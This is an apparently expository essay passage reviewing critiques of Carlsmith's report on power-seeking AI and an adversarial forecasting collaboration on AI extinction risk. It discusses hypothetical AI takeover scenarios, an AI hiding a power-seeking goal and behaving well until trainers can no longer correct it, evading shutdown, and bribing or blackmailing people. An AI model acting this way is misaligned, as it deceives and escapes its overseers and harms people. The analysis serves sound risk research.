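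Carlsmith replied that even a couch potato would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars. He thought it would be hard to build an AI that is as harmless as a couch potato but outperforms humans at science and strategy. He conceded that some excellent scientists are like couch potatoes in many ways, so it isn't hard to imagine more scientific ability without much more desire for power.

Garfinkel also wanted to distinguish single AI systems from large collections of them. Thousands of people and many pieces of software developed the International Space Station, and the AI that replaced them might also consist of many separate models. Misalignment could then come from how the models interact. If so, the training of any one model would matter less, and keeping humans in the loop would look more promising. Carlsmith agreed that it would be a mistake to predict Google's behavior as if it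 were a very big human. He kept his broad definition because he didn't want people to conclude that a modular system would have none of the problems he describes.

Garfinkel, too, found the disempowerment step unclear. One of his test cases was *The Age of Em*, a book by the economist Robin Hanson about a world run by computer emulations of human brains. Carlsmith called it an edge case if the emulations took over through voluntary trades whose result most humans would not have wanted on reflection. Garfinkel also asked whether humanity would lose its power piece by piece or in a single disaster. This affects the causal model, because people who lose power slowly have time to notice and respond. Carlsmith put most weight on two scenarios. In one, some AI systems gain a decisive advantage. In the other, misaligned systems all over the world gain power in different ways within about five years.

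Lifland and Thorstad wanted a clearer account of strategic awareness, a system's understanding of what it would gain from power over people. Thorstad also asked how much of the world a system would have to understand. In his *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), Aschenbrenner found the line between strategic awareness and planning unclear. Carlsmith answered that planning means using a model of the world to pursue objectives, while strategic awareness concerns how good that model is.

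Soares replaced the APS definition with his own concept, an AI that can carry out chains of thought long and deep enough to design something like lethal nanomachines. He warned that some of his apparent disagreement with Carlsmith might come from this substitution. Carlsmith replied that he had developed the idea of strategic awareness because an AI that doesn't understand what power would bring has no reason to seek it.

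### Causes outside the six steps

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, wanted warning shots to be a separate variable. In Carlsmith's argument, a trillion-dollar failure is a step towards catastrophe, but it could also frighten people into preventing one. A causal diagram can show both effects with two arrows of opposite sign, whereas a premise chain can show the second effect only as a lower probability at the next step.

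Soares thought trillion-dollar warning shots would be rare, because few AI systems would be capable enough to do that much damage but not capable enough to kill everyone. He also expected people to waste any warnings they got. He argued that COVID-19 was a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and he did not expect it to end the research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith pointed to the strong reaction against nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb one another's computing centers. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but thought an AI was unlikely to do that much damage and still be stopped. Their main disagreement about this extreme case is how likely it is.

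Levinstein asked for more attention to the possibility that humans give AI systems power willingly. An AI that is given power does not have to cause damage to get it, so this route could bypass the fourth step. Carlsmith was inconsistent on this point. He told Soares that basically any story of catastrophe implies a trillion dollars of damage. But when Garfinkel said he would rather skip that step, Carlsmith acknowledged that AI systems might outgrow human institutions, for instance by running a successful economy of their own.

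Levinstein also wanted to know more about the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AIs, and about advantages humans might have other than intelligence. Aschenbrenner's main objection concerned the balance of power. He wrote that China is a powerful agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and goals that many outsiders dislike, yet competition keeps it in check. He expected rival AIs to restrain a rogue AI in the same way, unless a single system suddenly became vastly more capable, which people in the field call "foom", or many systems deceived humans in similar ways for years.

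Carlsmith disagreed that a takeover needs either condition. No single human rules the world and humans constantly compete with one another, but chimpanzees still have no say in what happens to them. Misaligned AIs could likewise keep one another in check while humans lost out to all of them. The AIs could also be misaligned at the same time without conspiring, because nobody had worked out how to align such systems. Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith therefore disagree about the structure of the causal model. Aschenbrenner thinks competition between AIs blocks the path to disempowerment, while Carlsmith thinks it does so only if humans remain competitive themselves.

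The anonymous computer scientist wanted to include human misuse of AI, which Carlsmith had left out because his subject was AI systems that seek power for themselves. The computer scientist objected that the two dangers are correlated and that misuse might supply the warning shots. For example, if criminals used AI to shut down a power grid, governments might respond with rules that also made it harder to release a misaligned system. Misuse would then belong in the diagram even if the diagram's only outcome were an AI takeover.

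### Whether capability brings control with it

Wallace suspected that learning to build APS systems is closely connected with learning how their goals work. The anonymous engineer raised a similar possibility, that AI can't become much more capable until people have better control over its decisions. Aschenbrenner expected companies to solve the basic alignment problems anyway, because an AI that doesn't do roughly what its users want is useless to them.

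Wallace suspects that people can't build most of the systems they couldn't control. This would add a common cause to the diagram, with arrows from "engineers understand AI goals" to both the building of APS systems and their alignment. On Carlsmith's form, the objection appears only as a lower probability of alignment difficulty.

Soares linked the same two steps in a way that raises the risk. He thought the outcome would be fatal if alignment took longer than the time between the first sufficiently capable system and somebody's careless deployment of one, even if alignment wasn't extraordinarily hard. When Carlsmith asked how his numbers would change if such AI arrived after 2070, Soares said humanity's odds would be much better. Both influences could be real, since understanding could lower the risk while haste raises it.

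Recent history counts against the strong form of Wallace's suspicion. He doubted that anyone would teach an AI its goals with something as crude as training data, and he thought developers would need to understand very capable systems before they could build them. Developers now shape the behavior of language models largely through training, and they have built very capable models whose inner workings they still find hard to interpret. The weaker version, that an uncontrollable AI doesn't sell, has held up better, although it only covers faults that customers notice.

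### The link from misaligned goals to seeking power

Garfinkel found the discussion of instrumental convergence the least convincing part of the report. He accepted the traditional version, which holds that for the vast majority of possible objectives, defined over a detailed enough model of the world, the best plan involves gaining power in harmful ways. He doubted Carlsmith's further claim that an APS system that misbehaves because of a fault in its objectives will probably seek power too.

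Suppose trainers punish an AI for violence and for walking through a particular door marked "FIRE EXIT". The AI learns to avoid all violence but only that one door. In a new building, it walks through other fire exits but still hurts nobody. It is misaligned, but that gives it no reason to seek power. Carlsmith found the example useful. He suggested that seeking power is more closely connected with goals about outcomes than with rules about how to behave, and admitted that his report had not distinguished the two.

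Garfinkel's other example shows that the number of possible goals favoring an action doesn't determine how hard it is to train the action away. A toy car can leave its engine off, or turn it on and then choose one of three ways to change its speed at each of five moments. That gives 3⁵ = 243 possible journeys with the engine on and only one with it off. If every journey were equally likely to be the car's favorite, there would be a 99.6% chance that the car preferred to have its engine on. With ten choices at each moment, there would be 100,000 journeys with the engine on. Yet in both cases, a trainer who gives negative feedback whenever the engine starts will soon have a car that stays still.

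Garfinkel allowed that planning might make a difference, because an AI could work out a dangerous plan internally without trying it where its trainers could see. This was close to Carlsmith's main worry. An AI might develop a goal such as learning as much as possible about science, realize that its trainers would correct any attempt to seize power, and behave well until they could no longer correct it. The trainers would then be rewarding good behavior that came from bad motives. Carlsmith acknowledged that this is "a pretty specific kind of story", and that he would feel a lot better if he knew it would never happen.

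Garfinkel compared planes, which crash unless engineers take care, with trousers, which don't explode if made in any sensible way. He wasn't sure which of the two a useful AI would resemble. Carlsmith answered that if seeking power isn't a natural failure for these systems, "things are really looking up".

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the most developed version of this doubt, building on his earlier working paper *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He separates three claims that people often run together:

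- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power.

The case for AI catastrophe depends on the third claim, but most definitions of instrumental convergence state only the first. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI might similarly have many uses for power without being willing to disempower humanity to get it.

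Defenders usually support the third claim by arguing that people will deploy misaligned AIs and that misaligned AIs will seek catastrophic amounts of power. Thorstad replies that the first premise is plausible only for mild misalignment, such as an AI that slightly overvalues green tea. He argues that a misaligned AI would seek catastrophic power only if it cared far too little about human disempowerment, or valued something else so much that it outweighed any harm to humans.

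He accepts that training can produce the wrong goals. In one of his examples, an agent whose reward depended on seeing no dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. But he points out that many such examples involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the misalignment a catastrophe would require.

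Thorstad also tried a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In it, a superintelligence is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumors so it can run more trials. GPT-4o listed sensible research strategies and refused to consider the tumors. This is good evidence that language models don't take instructions as literally as Russell's machine, but weak evidence about their motives. Thorstad notes elsewhere in the paper that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have no reason to announce it.

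Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. They defined power as an agent's ability to achieve valuable states in the future, and aimed to show that most reward functions (rules for scoring outcomes) favor keeping options open. Thorstad argues that their theorem does not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit either. Garfinkel's car example illustrates one gap, which is that a result about most possible reward functions does not show which of them training will produce.

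The main statements of the opposing case are older than Thorstad's 2026 paper. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review an argument that, under certain assumptions, advanced AI systems are likely to seek power in dangerous ways. Thorstad quotes their definition of instrumental convergence as an example of the first, weakest claim. But the argument they review also includes reasons to think that AI systems might obtain power and that people might deploy such systems anyway.

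Carlsmith has moved some way towards the critics. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), he concedes that he paid too little attention to the structure of an AI's motives in his 2021 report. He now lists conditions that an AI must meet before it tries to take over. For example, it must consider going rogue as an option and be consistent enough to carry out its plan. He also argues that the AI's choice becomes much more complicated if a takeover would not be easy.

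Carlsmith and Thorstad still disagree about how an AI would value a successful takeover. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued cooperation at 60. It will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 60%, so greater capability makes an attempt more likely. Carlsmith describes this kind of trade-off. Thorstad's point is that an AI with ordinary scruples might value even a successful takeover less than cooperation, say at 20, because of the harm to humans, and so would not attempt one even if it were certain to succeed.

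Both could accept an arrow from severe misalignment to power-seeking, but Thorstad would reject one from misalignment in general. A diagram with separate nodes for severe and milder misalignment could represent both views. The remaining question would be how often training produces the severe kind.

### Drawing the tree from the good outcome

Carlsmith's argument lists what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Lifland and Soares both thought it should instead list what must go right for humanity to survive.

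Soares objected that the format of Carlsmith's argument pushes the answer towards survival. Catastrophe requires all six premises to hold, so survival requires only one to fail. If someone gives each premise a 50% chance, the chance of survival is 98%. If survival were instead the outcome that required six things to hold, the same answers would make it 2%. Restating Carlsmith's own argument in terms of survival doesn't change his estimate, because a 5% chance of catastrophe is the same as a 95% chance of avoiding it.

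Soares sketched an argument of that kind. To survive until 2070, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that is competent about alignment. He gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% as an illustration, saying that they were not his own numbers:

0.50 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.225

This makes the chance of survival 22.5% and the chance of catastrophe 77.5%. Carlsmith replied that the result depends on whether survival really needs all three conditions. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. Let s be the chance of surviving when at least one condition fails, and suppose that survival is certain when all three hold. Then

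P(survival) = 0.225 + 0.775 × s

| Chance of survival if a condition fails (s) | Survival | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.5% | 77.5% |
| 50% | 61% | 39% |
| 90% | 92% | 8% |

Carlsmith's argument has a similar gap, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises fails. In a discussion of his draft, he allowed that such cases might account for up to half of the risk from power-seeking AI. That would double his 5%, whereas his report adds only a percentage point or two. The product of his premises' probabilities is a minimum for the chance of catastrophe, and Soares's product is a minimum for the chance of survival, so one person could accept both. Carlsmith and Soares disagree about how much can go wrong before humanity is lost.

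This disagreement affects what would help. If researchers made alignment easy, the third premise in Carlsmith's argument would fail and the product of the premises' probabilities would fall to zero. In Soares's illustration, the probability of the second condition would rise from 75% to 100%, but the chance of survival would rise only from 22.5% to 30%, because humanity would still need the time and the competent research culture.

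Lifland compared the problem to a board game, in which players aim for positions from which they will probably win. A winning position here is one in which nobody will ever deploy an AI that disempowers humanity. Lifland thought Carlsmith's framing should be fine in principle but leads people to ask whether one particular AI will take over, when many developers might each build an AI that could. If twenty developers each had an independent 10% chance of deploying such a system, the chance of at least one deployment would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Real developers copy one another's methods and mistakes, so their risks aren't independent and the true figure would be lower. Still, a probability near 90% can be reasonable even if each developer is fairly careful.

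Carlsmith agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state where nobody deploys such systems. He objected to starting from a good future in general, because the argument would then have to cover misuse, mediocre outcomes and dangers unrelated to AI.

The same dispute underlies the multiple-stage fallacy, the tendency to get too low a total probability by splitting a prediction into many steps. Soares tested himself for it by quickly assigning probabilities to all six of Carlsmith's premises. Their product was 69%, compared with 77% for his own three-step version.

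A common cause can produce this error. Suppose there is a 50% chance that institutions respond incompetently to AI. If they do, a trillion-dollar failure has a 90% chance of happening, and so does disempowerment after it. If they respond well, both chances are 10%. Someone who considers each step separately will give it 50% and multiply to get 25%. The correct answer is

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41

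or 41%. The first failure is evidence that institutions are incompetent, which raises the probability of the second step to 82%.

Carlsmith answered that a good argument makes such a common cause a premise of its own. The possible common causes he named included general incompetence and a very fast jump in AI capability. But he saw no reason why the difficulty of alignment should depend on when AI arrives or how well institutions respond. He had also tried the argument with fewer premises, but he still wanted to split it into steps, because an argument without steps can hide how many things must go wrong. He thought even the simplest version of the worry contained about three separate claims: advanced AI arrives, alignment is hard, and people fail to solve it in time. Soares didn't think using fewer steps was enough. He wanted people to compare a list of what catastrophe needs with a list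 of what survival needs, and to reconcile the two.

Thomas Larsen, who later wrote the *AI 2027* scenario with Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, went through the six steps in an online comment and reached a similar view. He accepted the timelines step, but didn't think a catastrophe required strong incentives, since people might deploy dangerous systems just because they wanted to. He also didn't think it required alignment to be hard, because companies that spent a little extra on safety might lose out to those that didn't, somebody might use an obedient AI to set up a dictatorship, or people might permanently commit the future to bad values.

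The dictatorship and the bad values are outside the scope of Carlsmith's report, so they don't count against his estimate. The competition between companies is a more direct challenge, because it could end in the kind of takeover Carlsmith describes even if alignment took few resources. Larsen preferred a tree with more conditions, both those that could lead to disaster and those that might avert it, such as an agreement between countries to delay deployment.

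### How many reviewers kept the structure

The table lists each reviewer's structural objections. It leaves out comments that only explain a high or low probability, such as Tarsney's greater optimism about avoiding high-impact failures.

| Reviewer | Definitions | Missing causes | Links | How causes combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel | Objectives, modular systems, disempowerment | – | Misalignment need not lead to seeking power | – |
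| Thorstad | Planning, strategic awareness | – | Wants a better argument for instrumental convergence | – |
| Soares | APS systems | Deployment of systems that look unsafe | Less time makes alignment harder | Survival needs several things to go right |
| Aschenbrenner | Planning and strategic awareness overlap | Rival AIs | Useful AI needs basic alignment | Takeover needs a sudden jump or shared deception |
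| Lifland | Strategic awareness | Deployment of systems that look unsafe | – | Every developer must avoid disaster |
| Levinstein | – | Voluntary handover, aligned AIs, human advantages | Humans are not especially power-seeking | – |
| Nanda | – | Warning shots, biased decisions about deployment | – | – |
| Wallace | – | – | Building AI and understanding its goals go together | – |
| Anonymous engineer | – | – | Capability may require control | – |
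| Anonymous computer scientist | APS systems | Human misuse | Misuse and misalignment are correlated | – |
| Kokotajlo | – | – | – | – |
| Tarsney | – | – | – | – |

Only Kokotajlo and Tarsney did not ask to change the structure. Kokotajlo raised the multiple-stage fallacy, but as a reason to increase the probabilities. The number of reviewers who wanted changes overstates the disagreement, because the questionnaire invited objections and many of the objections were requests for an extra cause or a clearer term. Carlsmith could have added most of these to a diagram without removing anything.

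Four reviewers disputed something his argument depends on. Garfinkel and Thorstad doubted the link from misalignment to seeking power, Aschenbrenner thought a takeover needs a further condition, and Soares thought survival needs several things to go right. Soares gave the highest total of the twelve, and the other three gave three of the four lowest. Twelve hand-picked people can't establish a pattern, but in this group the most extreme estimates mostly came from people who disputed part of the structure. Reviewers who disagreed only about the numbers could still differ widely, as Kokotajlo's total was 65% and Tarsney's was 3.5%.

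## What two opposed groups of forecasters agreed on after eight weeks of debate

Carlsmith's reviewers all responded to an argument he had laid out for them. The Forecasting Research Institute, co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has instead asked worried and unworried forecasters to argue with each other. It first did this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, that the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and that neither group persuaded the other much. Their forecasts about the near future were often closer. The superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems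 reached that standard in 2025, earlier than either group expected.

Some readers of these results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk. To find out, the institute ran a smaller, more intensive exercise in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together under neutral moderators, describe each other's views fairly, and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed account of the exercise in December 2025.

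### Who took part and how far they moved

The skeptical and concerned groups had eleven members each. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned group was a mix of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The institute expected them to give estimates above 10%. It began its search with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

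The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics read a series of essays on AI risk and could question outside experts. Most of the debate took place on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with someone from the other group, where they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators led about 35 of these calls. The institute gave the participants made-up first names in its report.

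Both groups forecast whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, which the institute defined much more narrowly than Carlsmith did. Its definition covered only human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the world economy produces less than $1 trillion a year or fewer than a million people are alive. If AI systems took permanent control but let billions of people live, Carlsmith would probably count that as an existential catastrophe, but the institute would not. One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55%, partly because they gave more weight to a takeover that people survive.

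Over the eight weeks, the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The ratio between the two medians fell from 250 to about 167. The debate caused little of this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

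Other adversarial collaborations have also produced few clear conversions. When *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars had often run new studies together, whereas the forecasters had only arguments and the news to draw on.

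### How much a crux would close the gap

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The institute turned the best into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. All but one concerned events before the end of 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The institute then calculated the probability of catastrophe that their estimates implied if the event did not happen.

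It scored the questions in two ways. Value of information measures how much a person expects to learn about the risk from the answer. Let u be the person's current estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and r the estimate they would give after hearing a particular answer. The gain from that answer is

r × log(r/u) + (1 − r) × log((1 − r)/(1 − u))

The value of information is the improvement a person would expect in their log score, a standard measure of a forecast's accuracy, from learning the answer to a question. It averages the gains from "yes" and "no", weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is.

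Value of discrimination measures how much closer two people can expect to be once they know the answer. If their estimates are p and q, the institute adds up what each would gain by switching to the other's estimate if the other were right. The sum simplifies to

(p − q) × (log[p/(1 − p)] − log[q/(1 − q)])

The value of discrimination is this disagreement today minus the disagreement the two can expect after they learn the answer. It is negative if learning the answer would probably increase their disagreement.

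The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The table shows the answers of Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant. They were the median of the 121 possible pairs of opponents, with each pair ranked by the share of its disagreement that the answer would remove.

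| | Chance of the finding | Risk estimate now | If METR finds these abilities | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

For Yael, the value of information is about 1.4% of the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe happens. For Blake, whose estimate would hardly move, it is about 0.01%.

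To find the value of discrimination, the institute first combines their two estimates of how likely the finding is. It takes the geometric mean of their odds, which gives about 22%. The gap they can expect afterwards is then

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7

percentage points, about one point less than today. On the institute's logarithmic scale, the same answers remove 5.35% of the disagreement.

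If METR found these abilities, both Blake and Yael would become more worried, and the gap between their probabilities would grow in percentage points. They can expect to end up closer only because METR probably won't find them, in which case Yael would become less worried. Their reactions fit a parametric disagreement, although a few concerned participants would have moved in the opposite direction from Yael.

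A crux may close only 5% of the gap for reasons other than the two groups having little in common. The questions covered seven years of a 77-year forecast, and nobody estimated the risk if several of the events happened together. The skeptics' low estimates also limit how much they can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to 0.1%.

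### What the two groups had in common

At the end of the project, the institute asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups gave similar lists. Both said the skeptical case rests on the number of things that must go wrong, the difficulty of killing everyone, and the lack of real-world evidence. Both mentioned fast progress, the difficulty of alignment, instrumental convergence, and the commercial pressure to be careless as arguments for the concerned case. Blake also imitated the concerned group's irritation, accusing the skeptics of "smug dismissiveness".

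Rosenberg and colleagues infer from the similarity of the groups' lists that misunderstanding is probably not the main reason for the disagreement. However, they judged that similarity themselves, and some participants still complained that the other side misunderstood them. The lists do suggest that both groups knew the same possible causes and links, but a group could know about a link without accepting it.

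Only the concerned group's own list includes the argument that survival would require many things to go right. In this survey, the skeptics named the causes their opponents worried about but left out how some of those opponents thought the causes combine.

The groups also agreed that powerful AI is likely by 2100. The institute defined this as AI that outperforms humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median skeptic gave it a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%.

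The two groups disagreed about what would happen after powerful AI was built. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Three skeptics said never. The skeptics thought that the last few percent of tasks to be automated might matter a great deal, and that machines would take longer to master physical work than mental work. They also put the chance that people would build powerful AI but not deploy it widely at 20%, compared with the concerned group's 4%. Both groups' causal models therefore include powerful AI, but the skeptics' model has more conditions that must be met before it leads to the loss of human control.

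A survey of possible outcomes, suggested by one participant, shows where the estimates were furthest apart. In the table, "very low well-being" means people in the median country rate their lives below 4 out of 10, compared with about 5.7 in 2020–2022.

| Outcome | Concerned median | Skeptical median |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, people use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| By 2100, AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
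| By 2100, AI causes extinction unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| By 2100, AI leads to the population falling by more than half, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| By 2100, very low well-being, mainly because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
| By 2100, very low well-being, mainly because of AI without human intent | 1% | 2.5% |
| Any of these before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Any of these between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
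| Any of these between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The groups' probabilities differ by a factor of about 18 for extinction through human misuse and about 800, before rounding, for extinction that an AI causes intentionally. This suggests that much of their disagreement about extinction is about what AI systems would do of their own accord.

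The concerned group gives a 40% chance that at least one of these outcomes will happen within a thousand years, and the skeptics give 30%. Rosenberg and colleagues treat this as substantial evidence that the two groups disagree less over longer periods and about a wider set of harms. Most of the narrowing comes from the wider set of harms. The groups' final median forecasts for an existential catastrophe by 2100 differ by a factor of about 167. That factor falls to 4.6 when the forecasts cover all the harms in the table by the same deadline, and then to 1.3 when the deadline is extended by nine centuries.

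The skeptics' 30% and the concerned group's 40% are weaker evidence of a shared causal model than they might seem, because the two groups may have different harms in mind. The concerned group thinks the most likely harm before 2100 is that an AI deliberately kills everyone. The skeptics think it is that people use AI to make life miserable, for example through a worldwide surveillance state. Preventing the first would mean working on the AI's goals, while preventing the second would mean limiting the power of governments. The survey did not ask which harms people expected after 2100, when the skeptics think most of the danger lies. Their 30% could come from the concerned group's scenario happening later, or from something quite different.

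### Four areas of disagreement

Most of the written disagreement about catastrophe fell into four areas. The participants' comments make it possible to try sorting these into disagreements about causal links and disagreements about probabilities, though Rosenberg and colleagues do not do so.

The first area of disagreement is whether AI will become capable enough in time. Both groups expect research to produce powerful AI, so they differ largely over a number, which is how long the later stages will take. But they also disagree about what a catastrophe requires. Ash, a skeptic, doubted most extinction scenarios that did not involve great advances in robotics. Quentin, from the concerned group, thought an AI could bribe or blackmail people into doing physical work, or do everything it needed through computers. In Ash's view, a catastrophe needs capable robots as well as a capable AI, whereas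 in Quentin's, robots are only one of several ways for an AI to act on the world.

The groups also gave different weight to AI speeding up its own development. Several concerned participants expected AI to take over AI research and make it much faster, which would add an arrow to the causal model from AI capability back to AI progress. The skeptics talked more about the delays before people adopt a new technology. They did not deny that AI could improve itself, and one of them listed it among the concerned group's best arguments, so the groups may disagree about how strong these two opposing influences are.

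The closest the two groups came to disputing a causal link was over whether AI systems would develop goals that lead them to kill everyone. This resembles the dispute between Carlsmith and his critics over instrumental convergence. The skeptics generally accepted that an AI might seek power, but saw no good reason to think it likely. Gus, one of the skeptics who gave a number, thought there was a 15% chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction, and guessed that other skeptics would find this high. Gus put the overall chance of catastrophe at 0.5%. If every catastrophe Gus had in mind involved an AI with that goal, all the other conditions together would have a probability of about 3% (0.005 / 0.15 ≈ 0.033). Those conditions would then lower Gus's total more than doubts about the AI's goals would.

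Other skeptics rejected particular links. Dean argued that deceiving people takes effort and makes an AI perform worse, so developers would end up with honest systems. An anonymous skeptic fully expected a superintelligent AI to take power, but didn't think this would lead to disaster, because the AI would have learned human values from human data. Stella, from the concerned group, answered this kind of optimism by arguing that a model could learn to imitate human behavior without the inner processes that produce it in people, and might then behave quite differently in a new situation.

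The two groups' disagreement about how hard it would be to kill everyone is mainly quantitative. Claire, a skeptic, pointed to Iqaluit, a Canadian city of nearly 10,000 people that can be reached only by air or sea. Ike pointed out that more than seven million people would remain if only the rural subsistence population of Papua New Guinea survived. Riley, from the concerned group, expected that a very advanced civilization would need only the equivalent of a small laboratory to cause extinction.

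The institute also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, which doesn't depend on whether remote survivors can be reached. The concerned median was 32% and the skeptical median 1%, still a factor of 32 apart. The difficulty of reaching the last survivors therefore explains only some of the gap. Some skeptics also disagreed with the concerned group about the direction of one effect, because they thought that a more powerful AI would have less reason to kill anyone.

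The last area is whether society would respond well enough. Both groups had much the same causal model, in which visible harm leads to regulation and better safeguards, which then lower risk. They disagreed about how strong and fast the response would be. James, a skeptic, compared humanity to an immune system that reacts when an AI does something bad. Riley replied by citing the near misses of the Cold War and the slow response to climate change, and expected regulation to arrive years after the first problems.

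One concerned participant lowered an estimate from 21% to 18%, explaining that regulation had not really been part of the original model and now seemed somewhat likely to help. The participant had left out society's response because they hadn't been thinking about it, and adding it changed the estimate by only three percentage points. James saw a further complication, which he called the warning paradox. The more people worry about AI, the more they do about it, so a high forecast can help prevent the outcome it predicts. A diagram could show this as an arrow from expert concern to society's response.

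### What they trusted and where they started

The two groups would learn most about the risk from almost entirely different events. Besides the METR question, the concerned group's top cruxes were a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, a year-long declared war between major powers, and a change of mind among well-known alignment researchers. The skeptics' top cruxes included a technology capable of killing everyone, an AI that swung an election on its own initiative, and a developer having to shut down an expensive AI after it sought power.

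People can share a causal model and still have different cruxes. Suppose two people agree that a catastrophe requires both a dangerous AI and a weapon that can kill everyone. If one is sure about the weapon but unsure about the AI, and the other is sure about the AI but unsure about the weapon, they would want to know different things. The rankings of the questions are also uncertain, because each group had only eleven people. When Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly resampled the participants, they found that the order of most of the skeptics' questions could be due to chance.

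The question about solving alignment is more revealing, because both groups gave a solution by 2030 a 5% chance. If alignment were solved by then, the concerned group's median would fall from 25% to 2%, while the skeptics' would stay at 0.10%. A solution should greatly reassure someone who thinks most of the danger comes from misaligned AI. The skeptics may have thought the danger lay elsewhere, or they may not have trusted the judges, whom the concerned group would choose. Most skeptics would probably have adjusted their estimates slightly, since their median value of information was above zero, but not enough to show in the median estimate.

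Trust affected the highest-ranked cruxes too. The most informative question about events before 2030 was, for the skeptics, whether superforecasters would become more worried and, for the concerned group, whether alignment researchers would become less worried. The median skeptic would learn nothing from that change among alignment researchers. Gus explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so if they could not convince Gus now, a later change of mind might not either. These rankings show whose judgment each group respected, but little about its causal model.

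The groups also started from different assumptions. The skeptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone within a human lifetime, and the concerned group thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely alongside something much cleverer than themselves.

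Teshi, a concerned participant, said that skeptics started from what would have to happen for humanity to go extinct, while many concerned participants started from what would have to happen for it to survive. Carlsmith and Soares had split the same way. Three skeptics said their main disagreement with the other group was about the long chain of things that must go wrong for extinction to occur.

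Many skeptics also distrusted multi-step theoretical arguments, whatever their conclusion. Gus had discussed enough thought experiments at college to be highly skeptical of them. Blake suspected that reality would overwhelm any theory without a firm mathematical basis. Someone with this attitude could agree that every arrow in a causal diagram is possible and still give the diagram little weight. A real demonstration of a dangerous ability would impress them more, which may be why the METR question mattered to both sides.

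In one of the moderated calls, Blake and Wesley, a concerned participant, came closest to identifying their underlying disagreement. Wesley asked Blake to imagine a car whose accelerator is stuck. The driver can still steer, but the car keeps going faster. Wesley could not say exactly how the driver would die, but expected a crash unless someone fixed the engine. Blake would not be surprised by a crash either, but said that predicting extinction by 2100 was like predicting that the car would crash between mile marker 1 and mile marker 1.1. Blake suspected that people chose this century because they live in it.

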